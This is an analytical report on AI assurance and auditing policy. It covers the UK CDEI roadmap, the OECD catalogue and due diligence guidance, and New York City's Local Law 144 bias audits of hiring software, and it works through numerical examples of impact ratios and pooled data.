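None of the short roadmap's 25 footnotes refers to a paper from University College London. Most cite government documents, standards, and company announcements. The two clearly academic works are *Gender Shades*, cited as an example of independent research, and *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. Holistic AI says that the CDEI has cited Koshiyama's work, but the nearest thing to a citation in the CDEI's text is the mention of the survey in the April post.

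O'Neill is a surprising authority for a new auditing industry, because she warned in the lectures that the audits and targets then spreading through British public services could distort professionals' work and damage trust. The CDEI took up the distinction between trust and trustworthiness but left out this warning. O'Neill did want "ways in which we can actively check one another's claims", in a passage that the TEA platform quotes.

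Other ideas clearly came from outside computer science. The CDEI credits accountancy for the five elements of an assurance engagement. In its April post on types of assurance, it traces bias audits to social science, impact assessments to public policy, and red teaming to defence.

The list of techniques most closely matches the 2020 typology from the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, which the short roadmap doesn't cite. All four of the typology's terms, from "bias audit" to "algorithmic impact evaluation", appear in the extended roadmap, with "algorithmic" dropped. The CDEI's April posts also repeat the institute's point that people use "audit" for two different activities. The CDEI probably knew the typology, though it may have taken the terms from older usage. It also changed the meaning of "risk assessment", which covers harm to society for the Ada Lovelace Institute but harm to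 the business for the CDEI.

The roadmap shows fewer signs of the university's framework. The four risk verticals appear together only where the CDEI describes Holistic AI's software as providing assurance "across verticals of bias, privacy, explainability and robustness". The CDEI gave one example for most techniques, so the mention is not much of an endorsement. But it did not tell readers that Holistic AI's founders were also researchers at the university that had run its pilots. The roadmap omits the seven levels of access, although they would have suited its discussion of companies that refuse to share their models.

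The documents therefore show that the CDEI worked with the researchers and publicised their company, but not that it adopted their framework. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, also supported the proposal for an assurance industry. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes roadmap*, a summary of the announcement by the law firm Wiggin, reports similar calls from industry and lists the OECD and the World Economic Forum among the bodies that had identified the same gap.

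### Holistic AI's commentary

Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022) reviewed the plan in detail in an academic journal article, *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*. All six authors disclosed that they worked for Holistic AI. They did not mention that the roadmap used their company as an example, or that it drew on pilots with University College London, where three of them also worked.

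They mainly criticised the comparison with accountancy and cyber security. Both are mature industries with established rules, while AI covers a much wider range of products and changes faster. Standards take years to write, so new technology may overtake them. An assurance provider must also explain its findings to developers, officials and the public without leaving out anything important.

The criticism about speed is strongest against standards that set a pass mark for a particular kind of model. It is weaker against the management standards that the CDEI put first, because a rule that a company must monitor its systems can still apply when the technology changes. The CDEI had also written that no existing profession offered a complete model for AI assurance. It drew on accountancy mainly for the structure of an engagement, which doesn't depend on how fast the technology changes.

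Barrance and colleagues raised a problem that the CDEI had largely missed: until certificates exist, a company that assures an AI system gives it a kind of "implicit accreditation" and takes on some of the risk if the system fails. They wanted a short-term way for auditors and developers to share that risk. However, auditors who face no loss when they are wrong have less reason to be careful, and Holistic AI stood to benefit from any arrangement that limited its risk.

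Barrance and colleagues also doubted that companies would open their systems voluntarily. HireVue, for example, published an explanation of its interview software only after campaigners complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. They thought that researchers and industry could work together only if the law required more openness or companies' attitudes changed.

This conclusion is reasonable, and it also serves the interests of a company that sells audits. The same is true of their prediction that New York City's new law on hiring software would lead employers to audit systems used elsewhere. They did not ask whether an auditor can be independent of a paying client, the hardest question for their own business.

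### Can a market do the job?

Companies will pay to avoid their own losses, but much of the harm from AI falls on other people. Suppose 70 per cent of hiring tools are sound. A sound tool is worth £100,000 to an employer, and a faulty one costs it only £50,000 because rejected applicants bear most of the harm. An employer that buys a tool without an audit gains £55,000 on average. A perfect audit would raise this to £70,000, so the employer would pay at most £15,000 for it, however much the applicants lose. If assurance is voluntary, companies will therefore buy too little of it for systems that mostly endanger other people.

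The CDEI said regulators should make companies accountable for these harms and say how much assurance each use requires. Fines or liability would then give employers a reason to pay for audits that protect applicants. But the roadmap does not propose a general legal duty to have AI audited, and the CDEI had warned that the government might prefer to avoid specific rules. Companies that took part in *Industry temperature check*, a later study on the government's website of what helps and hinders assurance, named the need to comply with regulation as a key source of demand.

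Some of that demand could come from abroad. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) presented the draft as a reason to build an assurance industry. To sell in Europe, British companies would need evidence that they met the European rules, even if the UK passed none of its own.

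Another objection is that auditors can find faults but can't make anyone fix them. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) argues that identifying and assessing risks doesn't ensure that anyone avoids them, and calls for independent audits and oversight bodies alongside companies' own assessments. The CDEI would probably have agreed, since it described assurance as one part of governance and expected regulators to keep inspecting high-risk or contentious uses themselves. The disagreement is more about whether the assurance market or regulatory enforcement should come first. The CDEI hoped that a working market would free regulators to concentrate on the hardest cases, but a client can ignore a private auditor's bad report unless a regulator is already prepared to act on it.

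Private auditors also depend on the client for access. The CDEI acknowledged that companies may refuse to hand over models and data for fear of losing trade secrets, and wrote that auditors would need enough access to reach a sound conclusion while protecting those secrets. It did not propose a way to compel companies that refuse. Job applicants, unlike buyers, usually can't avoid such a vendor.

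The government's ambitions for the industry may also have conflicted with its purpose. Philp predicted a "multi-billion pound industry", and the CDEI expected assurance to increase the use of AI. But justified trust sometimes means using AI less, because an auditor who finds a dangerous system should persuade people not to use it. The five-year vision covered the range of services and their possible value to the economy, but included no target for how many faulty systems auditors should catch.

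## The OECD's tool catalogue and accountability guidance

The CDEI wanted a British industry that would check AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries, was trying to address the problem that a company selling AI in several countries could face different expectations in each about how to manage its risks. The OECD can't make laws for companies, but it can agree standards with its member governments, which then promote them at home.

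Those governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. Five of the ten principles apply to everyone who builds or runs AI and cover well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five advise governments on matters such as research funding and training. According to the OECD, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019, and ministers revised that text in May 2024.

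An auditor can do little with principles this broad, because "fairness" alone is not a suitable criterion. The OECD has since added a catalogue of tools, a four-step procedure and detailed guidance for companies.

### The catalogue

A working group of the OECD's expert network spent a year studying how people were trying to put the Principles into practice. It published a framework for comparing these methods, the OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021). The OECD sorts the tools into three kinds:

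- **Technical tools** deal with matters such as bias detection, explainability, robustness and security. A program that compares selection rates for men and women is one example.
- **Procedural tools** guide people through managing a system or its risks. Google's five-stage method for internal audits would fit here.
- **Educational tools** inform or train the people who build AI or feel its effects, such as recruiters who have to interpret a model's scores.

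A single audit can use more than one kind of tool. The auditor of a hiring model might calculate selection rates with a technical tool, but would need a procedure to decide which groups to compare and what to do about a gap between them.

The working group also planned a live database to which users would submit tools, as described in the OECD's *From principles to practice*. This became the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, which also includes UK government case studies of how British firms have used AI assurance techniques.

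The OECD does not check that the tools in its catalogue work. A buyer could easily miss this, since a listing on an intergovernmental organisation's website looks like approval.

### Faults in governance tools

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined whether such tools deserve trust. Its report *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed 18 "AI governance tools", meaning software or written methods for measuring or managing AI risks. Governments and multilateral organisations used these tools in places including Australia, Canada, Dubai, Ghana, Singapore, the UK and the US.

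The reviewers found what they called "faulty fixes" in 38 per cent of the tools, presumably seven of the 18. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, a tool could count as faulty for lacking the usual quality checks for software, or for including a measurement method that research had shown was unsuitable outside its original use. The figure therefore measures weak design and documentation, and doesn't show how many audits went wrong as a result.

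One of the methods was the four-fifths rule, which US regulators introduced in 1978 to detect possible discrimination in hiring. Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports that three tools referred to the rule without proper context, and some applied it outside employment or outside the United States. US employment officials had warned against using it as the only test. Many of the vendors that the Information Commissioner's Office audited also used the rule, although they were testing products under British law.

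The rule can fail badly outside hiring because it compares success rates, which can hide a large difference in failure rates when most people succeed. Suppose a bank approves 90 per cent of loan applications from one group and 75 per cent from another. The ratio is 83 per cent, so the bank passes, but applicants in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected (25 per cent against 10 per cent).

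The reviewers were also concerned about SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's results, which six of the 18 tools mentioned. SHAP divides the credit for a single result among the model's inputs. LIME builds a simple approximation of the model that holds only for cases similar to the one being explained. People misuse both methods when they treat an explanation of one result as a description of the whole model. For example, hiring software might ignore career breaks of up to a year but heavily mark down longer ones. For an applicant with a three-month break, LIME could correctly show that the break made almost no difference. An auditor who generalised from that applicant would miss the penalty for longer breaks.

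Kaye and Dixon found 15 entries in the OECD's catalogue that used or mentioned the four-fifths rule, SHAP or LIME. Some of these entries may be harmless, since SHAP is a reasonable way to tell one applicant why a model gave them a low score. The 15 entries are therefore more useful as a list to check than as a measure of how much of the catalogue is faulty. The 38 per cent figure does not apply to the catalogue.

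Both critics had contributed to the OECD's work. Dixon helped create the catalogue, and Kaye was a member of the expert group on AI risk and accountability.

Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns. She said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. It was working on a way for people to report problems with tools.

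A reporting system would help only after somebody had used a faulty tool and noticed the fault. Kaye and Dixon wanted developers to document their tools properly and adopt a quality-management cycle like that in the international standard ISO 9001, which would catch some faults earlier. Some of the tools came from companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft, which sell the kinds of systems the tools measure. The catalogue could disclose this conflict of interest without the OECD having to test the tools.

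The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) gives much of this work to companies. It asks developers to try to ensure that tools for measuring risk have "proven, quantifiable utility" and have been tested. This is the right standard, but a small firm that can't judge its own hiring model probably can't judge the software that tests it. The OECD suggests that smaller firms pool their resources, and they could sensibly use those resources to test common tools together.

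### From a list to a procedure

A company can use a catalogue to find a tool but not to decide when to use it. In March 2022 an OECD official presented a draft procedure in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022). It had five steps for a company to repeat at every stage of a system's life: define, assess, mitigate, monitor and assure. In the last step, the company would verify its work, for example through an audit or certification, and communicate the result.

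The final version, published as the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (February 2023), has four steps. The table compares them with two established frameworks. ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing risks of any kind, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its framework specifically for AI.

| OECD step | What the company does | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | Nearest NIST function |
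|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Sets the scope, context and criteria, including which principles and people matter | Scope, context, criteria | Map |
| Assess | Identifies risks to individuals, groups and society, and judges their likelihood and severity | Risk assessment | Measure |
| Treat | Stops, prevents or reduces harm, in proportion to the risk | Risk treatment | Manage |
| Govern | Builds a culture of managing risk, monitors the process, keeps records and consults people | Monitoring, review, recording and reporting | Govern |

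The OECD no longer treats "assure" as a separate step. It instead lists auditing, along with standards, indicators and certification schemes, among the mechanisms for carrying out all four steps. This is more accurate in one respect, because an audit can be useful well before the end of a project. But a company can now complete every step without anyone outside checking its work. The draft did not require an independent auditor either, but it would have made that gap easier to notice.

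### One hiring system in four steps

Suppose a retailer wants to buy software that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for a recruiter.

In the "define" step, the retailer first describes the system. The OECD has a separate classification framework for this, with five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. Under "people and planet", the retailer might note that applicants can't opt out. Under "data and input", it might note that the vendor trained the model on past hiring decisions. The retailer then chooses its criteria. The OECD doesn't set pass thresholds, so the retailer decides that shortlisting rates for qualified men and women may differ by at most five percentage points.

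The *assess* step is the first place for an audit. The auditor runs past applications through the software and passes it after finding that it shortlists 79 per cent of qualified men and 75 per cent of qualified women.

But the auditor also looks for risks that the criterion doesn't cover. Among qualified applicants, the software shortlists 80 per cent of those who have never taken a career break and only 60 per cent of those who have. If a quarter of the women and one in twenty of the men have taken a break, the software will shortlist 75 per cent of the women and 79 per cent of the men, the rates that passed the criterion. The four-point gap between the sexes comes from a twenty-point gap between applicants with and without a career break, which the retailer had not thought to measure. The OECD describes the steps as iterative, with the findings of one feeding into the others, so the retailer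 should go back and add a criterion on career breaks.

The OECD also asks companies to consider whether small risks add up to a larger one. This software has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting a qualified applicant with a career break. If three employers judged the same CV independently, each with that chance of rejecting it, all three would reject it about 6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If all three used this software with the same settings, they would make the same decision, so the chance of all three rejecting it would be 40 per cent. The retailer's auditor can't see this because the retailer has records only of its own applicants, so the vendor or a regulator would have to investigate.

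*Treat.* The retailer can ask the vendor to retrain the model, have a recruiter review every rejected applicant with a career break, or decide not to buy. Retraining could create a new problem, so the retrained model should be tested again on the same applications.

*Govern.* The retailer puts a senior manager in charge, keeps records, monitors the results and tells applicants how it uses the software. A year later, an auditor could check whether recruiters are reviewing the rejected applicants. This second kind of audit relies more on interviews and records than on test data. It may also be more important, because the British regulator found that many employers were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

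### The 2026 guidance

The OECD next set out to compare its four steps with the main standards and frameworks, including those from the European Union, NIST and ISO. It published *Common Guideposts to Promote Interoperability in AI Risk Management* later in 2023. OECD governments approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in January 2026. The OECD released the guidance at the AI summit in India that year, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian body that promotes OECD standards on business conduct.

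The guidance fits AI into a procedure that the OECD already recommended to multinational companies for problems such as child labour and pollution. It has six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track whether this worked.
5. Communicate what the company did.
6. Help to put right any harm that has happened.

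The last step is the main addition to the four steps from 2023, which are about managing risks and have no separate stage for people a system has already harmed. If the retailer discovers that it wrongly rejected applicants, it should try to put them in the position they would otherwise have been in, perhaps by considering them again or paying compensation.

The guidance also covers a company's suppliers and customers, and the company's duties depend on how closely it is involved in the harm. A company that *causes* harm should stop and repair the damage. One that *contributes* to harm should end its contribution, help to repair the damage and use its influence on the others involved. One that is only *directly linked* to harm, through a business partner, should use its influence on that partner.

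The OECD illustrates the difference with a company that sells software for monitoring staff. A buyer with a record of illegal union-busting uses it to find and dismiss workers who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because the product's design and the buyer's record made it likely. In a second case, a university gets the same software for a study of productivity, then uses it to secretly monitor its employees. The seller has not contributed to that harm because it had no good reason to expect it.

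By the same reasoning, a retailer that rejects people because of a faulty ranking probably causes the harm, and a vendor that sold the software despite clear signs of the fault contributes to it. An audit report can help determine whether the vendor contributed, since it records what the vendor knew before the sale. A vendor with doubts about its product therefore has a reason to order a narrow audit.

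### Where audits fit in the guidance

The OECD's examples of potentially high-risk uses, taken partly from the EU's AI Act, include software that sorts CVs. The OECD places audits mainly in step 4, where a company can use internal or third-party audits to check whether it has kept its own commitments. The OECD's glossary lists independent, third-party audits as one possible form of tracking. In step 6, the OECD mentions audits by independent panels from several disciplines as a way to support remedies. Those auditors would establish what went wrong for people who have already complained.

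In the earlier steps, companies that use AI in their products can also test it themselves where technically feasible. If a vendor won't provide enough information about a product's risks, customers can consult academic studies or non-profit reports. Audits like *Gender Shades* can therefore inform purchasing decisions even when the seller never agreed to the test.

The OECD also says that auditors need good records. It suggests that developers document their data sources, complete code, parameters and computing requirements, along with the system's known biases and the thresholds for monitoring it. An auditor with these records would have something close to white-box access. But the guidance gives auditors no right to see them, and the OECD says that transparency to the public need not include proprietary code. Nor does it say how much access an auditor needs to reach a given conclusion,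 which the University College London scale is meant to address.

Companies can also save effort by concentrating on what the OECD calls *control points*, the few large firms on which many others depend. These may include chip makers and developers of general-purpose models. Such firms usually face audits or regulation already, so checking that they do their own due diligence gives customers "some comfort". This comfort would be limited for the retailer, because a model's developer may have tested it carefully for security flaws but never examined how it ranks people with career breaks.

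### A voluntary standard with a complaints procedure

The guidance is voluntary, although some laws now include duties based on the OECD's standards. Its one means of applying pressure is a complaints process run by *National Contact Points*, which are offices set up by governments that support the OECD's rules for multinational companies. Any person or organisation can complain that a company has broken those rules, so a trade union could bring a case about the retailer's software on behalf of rejected applicants. The contact point offers mediation and must issue a final statement. A company that cares about its reputation may take this seriously, but the process depends on agreement between the two sides.

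OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the final text for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for stronger wording, still considers the guidance useful. The OECD says it avoided committing to a fixed set of risks so that the text would not go out of date.

The guidance includes examples of harm as illustrations, from biased welfare decisions to data centres that use scarce water, but each company identifies its own priorities. The retailer that measured only the gap between men and women could therefore have followed the procedure in good faith and still missed the people with career breaks. The OECD's main protection against this is consultation, which the guidance covers in more detail than most other frameworks. Workers or applicants might have mentioned career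 breaks at the start. A fixed minimum list for high-risk uses such as hiring would protect applicants even when a company consults badly, and the OECD could update the list separately from the main text.

### Which research reached the OECD

The OECD's AI website published posts by members of the University College London team in 2021, 2022 and 2024, each with a disclaimer separating the writers' views from the OECD's. In the 2022 post, Koshiyama and colleagues presented their paper on auditing algorithms. The 2024 post, published after the EU had completed its rules for auditing large online platforms, contrasted those governance audits with the technical audits that New York City requires for hiring software.

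Koshiyama also sits on one of the OECD's expert groups. Membership gives him a chance to influence its work, but it is weak evidence of whose ideas the OECD used, since the group behind the 2026 guidance alone has more than 100 members. The appearance of Holistic AI's products in the catalogue is even weaker evidence, because the OECD neither vets nor endorses what it lists.

There is less evidence that the OECD cited the paper. The catalogue entry that credits Holistic AI's five criteria to "Koshiyama et al (2021)" describes the company's own product, so it doesn't show that OECD officials relied on the paper. Holistic AI says the OECD has cited Koshiyama's work, a claim that may refer to the posts.

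The 2026 guidance shows no sign of adopting the team's work. None of its 41 references is to that work, and neither the text nor the notes mention the university, the researchers or their company. One passage, which credits the OECD's 2023 report as a source, describes a range of access to a model from "black box" to "full transparency". This range resembles the university's levels, but it describes how much an attacker might know about a model rather than what an auditor can see and test.

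Wyckoff's 2022 draft resembles the university's framework more closely. Three of the draft's five steps (assess, mitigate and assure) match three of the framework's four activities. But these terms are common in risk management, and Wyckoff's slides list work by the EU, the US and ISO as inputs. The OECD later dropped two of the three terms.

The influence of ISO and NIST is much easier to establish. The OECD says it identified the four steps from NIST's framework, ISO 31000, its own due diligence guidance "and others". The wording of the steps supports this account. "Define scope, context, and criteria" is almost the title of a section in ISO 31000, "treat" is that standard's usual term for dealing with a risk, and "govern" is one of NIST's four functions. The unnamed "others" could include academic work, but the named sources are enough to explain all four steps.

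The 2026 guidance draws on some outside research. The OECD cites Irene Solaiman's 2023 paper, which ranks generative AI releases from fully closed to fully open, and uses this ranking to advise companies on launching a system gradually. It also cites a survey of experts from the Centre for the Governance of AI and an incident response plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Besides Holistic AI's founders, the OECD heard from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing firm. She wrote a note to a different part of the organisation, its Competition Committee, in 2023.

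British policy is more visible in the guidance than British academic research. For each of the six steps, the OECD lists related passages from other frameworks, and every list includes the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*. The OECD matches the UK's "bias audit" to identifying and assessing harm, and the UK's "compliance audit" to tracking results, but warns that these matches don't make the frameworks equivalent. Ideas from University College London could have reached the OECD indirectly through the UK government, but the CDEI's roadmap had not adopted the university's framework either.

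## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software

New York City made one kind of audit compulsory, whereas the OECD's guidance is voluntary and the CDEI hoped that companies would choose to buy assurance. Under Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, employers may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023, after two delays. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

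### Who needs an audit

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The software counts as such a tool only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

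Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on its procedures as well as its software. For example, an employer needs one if it gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each, but not if it gives all three equal weight.

Before using a covered tool, an employer must publish on the employment section of its website:

- the date of the latest audit and the date it started using the tool
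- the source of the audit's data and an explanation of it
- the number of applicants in each group, with their selection or scoring rates and impact ratios
- the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know.

The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

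An auditor isn't independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or hold a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Employers choose and pay their auditors, so the audit fee evidently doesn't count as a disqualifying interest.

Vendors have no duties under the law. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, even though the employer itself usually can't inspect the software. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate local employers but not developers based elsewhere. The rules also leave auditors to work out what access and evidence they need, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* cites as an example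 of a wider problem.

### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These figures come from an invented example in the city's rules:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
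|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Men and women are selected at almost equal rates here, but Black men are selected clearly less often than white men. The ratio for Native American women is much less reliable, because selecting one more of the 17 women would raise it from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they justify this and publish the group's numbers. The law does not cover age or disability.

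The law sets no minimum ratio. The city did not adopt the federal four-fifths rule, which would set the minimum at 0.8. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking anti-discrimination law.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and works out what share of each group scored above it. In the city's example, 54.3 per cent of men and 44.7 per cent of women scored above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

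The city's first draft used the ratio of the groups' average scores. Suppose a tool gives every man 60 points and every woman 50. The ratio is 0.83, which looks tolerable, yet any pass mark between the two scores would reject every woman. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) found that the draft measure consistently under-detected bias. Adriano Koshiyama, of the University College London group, co-wrote the paper.

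Using the median reveals the disparity in that case but not in others, because employers rarely set the cutoff at the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if 16 men and 4 women have the top 20 scores, and the employer interviews only those 20 people, it selects 16 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.25. Filippi and colleagues recommended calculating several measures, which would make such a gap harder to miss.

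### How pooled data can hide a disparity

Auditors can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In this made-up case, two employers have large disparities in opposite directions:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6, for women |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6, for men |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

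Both employers could legally publish the 1.0. An employer may rely on pooled data if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the pool. They also allow an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a separate audit, to choose a pooled audit instead.

Pooling can hide one employer's disparity even if no other employer has the opposite disparity. Suppose an audit pools Employer A's 200 applicants with 9,800 from other employers, half of them men and half women, and those other employers select 40 per cent of each sex. The pooled rates are 40.2 per cent for men and 39.8 per cent for women, so the ratio is 0.99, although Employer A still selects women at only three-fifths of the rate for men.

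Some pooling is justified because a new user has no data and a small employer may have too little to tell a real disparity from chance. Pooled results also give a vendor's customers a rough idea of how the tool performs. But an employer with enough data for its own audit has no good reason to rely on pooled results. The city could require every employer to publish its own ratio beside the pooled one, with a warning when the numbers are small.

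The same thing can happen within one company if it favours men for some jobs and women for others. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not addressing the difference between an overall impact ratio and the ratio for each position.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its published audit contained. They also found identical results in reports posted by different employers. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools seemed to share some analyses. This may be legal pooling, but job applicants learn little from shared results about the particular employer they are applying to.

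### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They behaved like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, but did not submit applications. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements.

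The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant jobs. It also included employers found in an earlier search, some of which the researchers already knew had posted audits. Including them probably made the count somewhat higher than a random sample of similar employers would have produced.

About 5 per cent of the 267 employers posted reports, but nobody knows how many had to, so the share that broke the law is unknown. All of those required to post could have complied with the audit requirement if only 14 employers used covered tools, but only a tenth complied if 140 did. Sharma and Molamohammadi come close to saying that about 95 per cent broke the law when they write that only 5 per cent of employers posted "required reports".

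An outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." They list seven possible reasons for the absence. The right-hand column shows how the city's rules apply to each.

| Explanation | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer has no covered tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
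| It uses the tool while waiting for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit but won't publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by post or email | Not for the notice, but the audit must still be online |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Probably, since they must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some may have been right. One of the other three used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs. The law can therefore reduce the use of hiring software, but this helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace it are less biased. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for recruiters.

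Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. The two changes would work best together, because a missing registration would then be strong evidence that an employer known to use such software had broken the law.

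### Audits that employers keep to themselves

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and only nine were below 0.8. These results look fairly good, but there is reason to think employers withhold the bad ones.

In interviews for a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These are recollections from people who sell audits, and the public can't check them against the unpublished reports. They are consistent with one case that Wright and colleagues found, in which an employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't explain why, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

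An employer with a bad audit may save money by breaking the city's law and not publishing the results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. That figure assumes one violation a day, but the law doesn't say whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the fines.

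According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors also said in interviews that they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's vagueness would let dishonest firms choose favourable data.

### What is in the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, including some vendors. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. DCI Consulting Group and Holistic AI, the company founded by the University College London researchers, had each carried out a fifth of them.

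At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This share can be much higher than the earlier study's nine in 386 because it counts audits rather than individual ratios, and an audit with every category in the city's example contains 23 ratios. If 2.3 per cent of ratios were below 0.8, independently of one another, about 42 per cent of such audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered many more audits. The low ratios all came from comparing groups by race or by race and sex combined, not from comparing men with women overall.

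Missing information makes even the good results doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but they don't have to work out how much including those people could change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues did that calculation. Suppose *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate is between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For example, suppose a tool selects half the men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 30 per cent and the ratio 0.6. If it selected them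 all, the women's rate would be higher than the men's.

On this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Even the lower figure means an employer often can't use its audit to rule out a large disparity.

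Some of the data had no clear connection with real applicants. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the rules allow test data, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which should give every group about the same result whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

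The calculations also varied. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 under the city's definition, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison. Some auditors also declared that a tool had "passed", although the city sets no pass mark. For one of these auditors, the researchers found no published report of a tool failing on anything.

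Some of these faults would be easy to correct. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the writers' audit firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance with the law. A standard program could stop auditors from choosing different comparison groups, but it couldn't recover applicants' missing details or make an employer publish the result.

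### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged that enforcement "ineffective".

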